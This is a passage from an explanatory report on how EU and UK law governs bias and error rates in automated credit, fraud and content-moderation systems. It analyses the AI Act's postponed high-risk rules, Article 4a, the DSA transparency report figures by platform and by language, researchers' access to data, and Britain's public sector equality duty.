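The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Providers of the listed systems do not yet have to comply with Article 15(4).

A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The Act doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If retraining doesn't count, a lender could put a credit model into service in November 2027 and keep retraining it outside the rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

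### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age isn't in this category, so a bank needs no special permission to compare error rates by age. The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, extends this permission to providers and users of all AI systems, including moderation and fraud models.

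The extension applies to biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The operator must show that using the data is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. The Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

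Article 4a permits these checks but doesn't require them. Some of its safeguards could make long-term monitoring harder. The operator must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. It could keep each group's past error rates, but it could no longer run an old and a new model on the same people and compare the results by ethnicity. The operator also can't share the data with other parties, which seems to rule out the trusted third party that Xin and colleagues discuss.

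### The accuracy figures platforms publish

The DSA, by contrast, relies partly on publicity. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, platforms must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Reports are due at least once a year, or twice a year for very large platforms (those with at least 45 million users in the EU), according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. Very large platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language.

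Until recently, each company chose its own report format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common, machine-readable templates, and the first reports to use them cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports of eight very large platforms. The first three columns of figures below come from five of those reports. Precision is again the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful cases the system catches.

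| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful cases | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less | About 0.02% or less |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% | 0.6% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% | Over 40% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% | Under 0.001% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

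The reports don't have to give a false positive rate, but if a platform measured all three figures on the same cases, the last two columns follow from them. With p as the share of harmful cases,

p = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The earlier formula linking precision to the false positive rate then gives the last column, since recall is one minus the false negative rate.

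The results suggest that the platforms measured different things. TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of its test cases broke the rules, so the cases probably came from videos it already suspected. The high false positive rate applies to the few harmless videos in that selection and doesn't show how often TikTok flags ordinary ones. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same cases, because a system with its precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least 89%. Snapchat's figures may be averages of separate results.

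Ranking the platforms by any of these columns would be a mistake. YouTube's accuracy is high, but on a sample where 1% of cases were harmful, a system that never flagged anything would have scored about the same. YouTube also reported some figures as ranges, so the single values may be approximate.

### Errors by language

Only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of LinkedIn, stating in one place that it covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.

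Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Country is a poor substitute, since a figure for Belgium would mix Dutch, French and German with every other language people use there. Even figures for every official language would leave out Arabic and Turkish, which many EU residents speak, and would group all English speakers together, whatever their dialect. None of the required breakdowns covers age, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

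The DSA also requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. The eight platforms sent about 630 million in half a year. Researchers can't link a statement to a particular post or user, so they can't check whether the decision was right or whom it affected. The counts are also unreliable. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but sent 0.15 million statements for such actions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation, but marked none of their statements as fully automated.

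### What an outsider could detect

In theory, the new format lets an outsider follow Facebook's figures for, say, Polish from one half-year to the next. A sharp fall in precision would be a reason to ask questions, as would a large, lasting difference between two languages if the platform tested both in the same way. Such comparisons are much harder for periods before the second half of 2025 because the formats differ. Later revisions can also matter. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) appeared in April, about a month after version 1.0, although the company kept the original online.

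A cumulative shift within one language could be invisible. Suppose that 2% of posts in a language are abusive. As in the earlier example, over 20 releases the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2.65% for a group that writes a tenth of the harmless posts, and stays at 1% for everyone else. Over the same releases, retraining against abusers raises recall from 60% to 70%.

| Measure | Before | After 20 releases |
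|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Precision | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| Recall | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Smaller group's false positive rate (not published) | 1.00% | 2.65% |

Wrongful flags on the smaller group multiply even though every published figure improves. With daily retraining, a half-yearly report would also combine results from about 180 versions of the model, so an outsider couldn't tell which update caused a change, or whether the operator made that update to counter abusers.

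Users' complaints are another public source of evidence about platforms' mistakes. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. Like appeals, these disputes show that platforms make mistakes, but not how often they make them.

### Risk assessments and researchers' access to data

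Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must consider how their moderation systems contribute to these risks, and reassess before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. A platform could use the assessment to test whether its filters' error rates are diverging between groups, but the article doesn't require this test, even when the filters are retrained.

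The public summaries are much broader. In July, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, published its second report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* covers an earlier official report that listed automated detection among the measures against risk and described platforms' measures as effective. Treating detection only as a remedy could draw attention away from the people it wrongly flags, even though it may well protect users overall.

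Article 40 lets approved researchers look beyond the published averages by asking a very large platform for internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A team could request decisions on a random sample of posts before and after several updates, label the posts itself, and compare error rates across groups. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial barriers to using this right. The platform can also object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, and this objection is likely to be strongest for systems that spammers want to study. Researchers also can't get model versions or group data that the platform never kept.

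### Britain's equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, across characteristics such as age, race, sex and disability. This duty doesn't depend on a list of high-risk systems. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without satisfying itself that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The force had to check even though the manufacturer wanted to keep its training data secret.

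The same reasoning should apply to automated fraud checks. The duty is ongoing, so an authority that tested its first model would have good reason to test later versions too. But the duty requires authorities to consider equality, not to achieve equal error rates, and it doesn't generally cover private banks or platforms.

The Department for Work and Pensions' 2025 assessment of its model for benefit advances is the kind of check the duty calls for. In the EU, a similar system would probably be classed as high-risk and face more detailed requirements for records and monitoring, but these don't yet apply. The British duty already applies, but it doesn't require the department to publish false positive rates for each version. If the department published the assessment's table after every retraining, outsiders could see whether referrals of older claimants were rising relative to referrals of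 people aged 35 to 44. They would still miss a rise that affected every age group equally, because the table gives only ratios.
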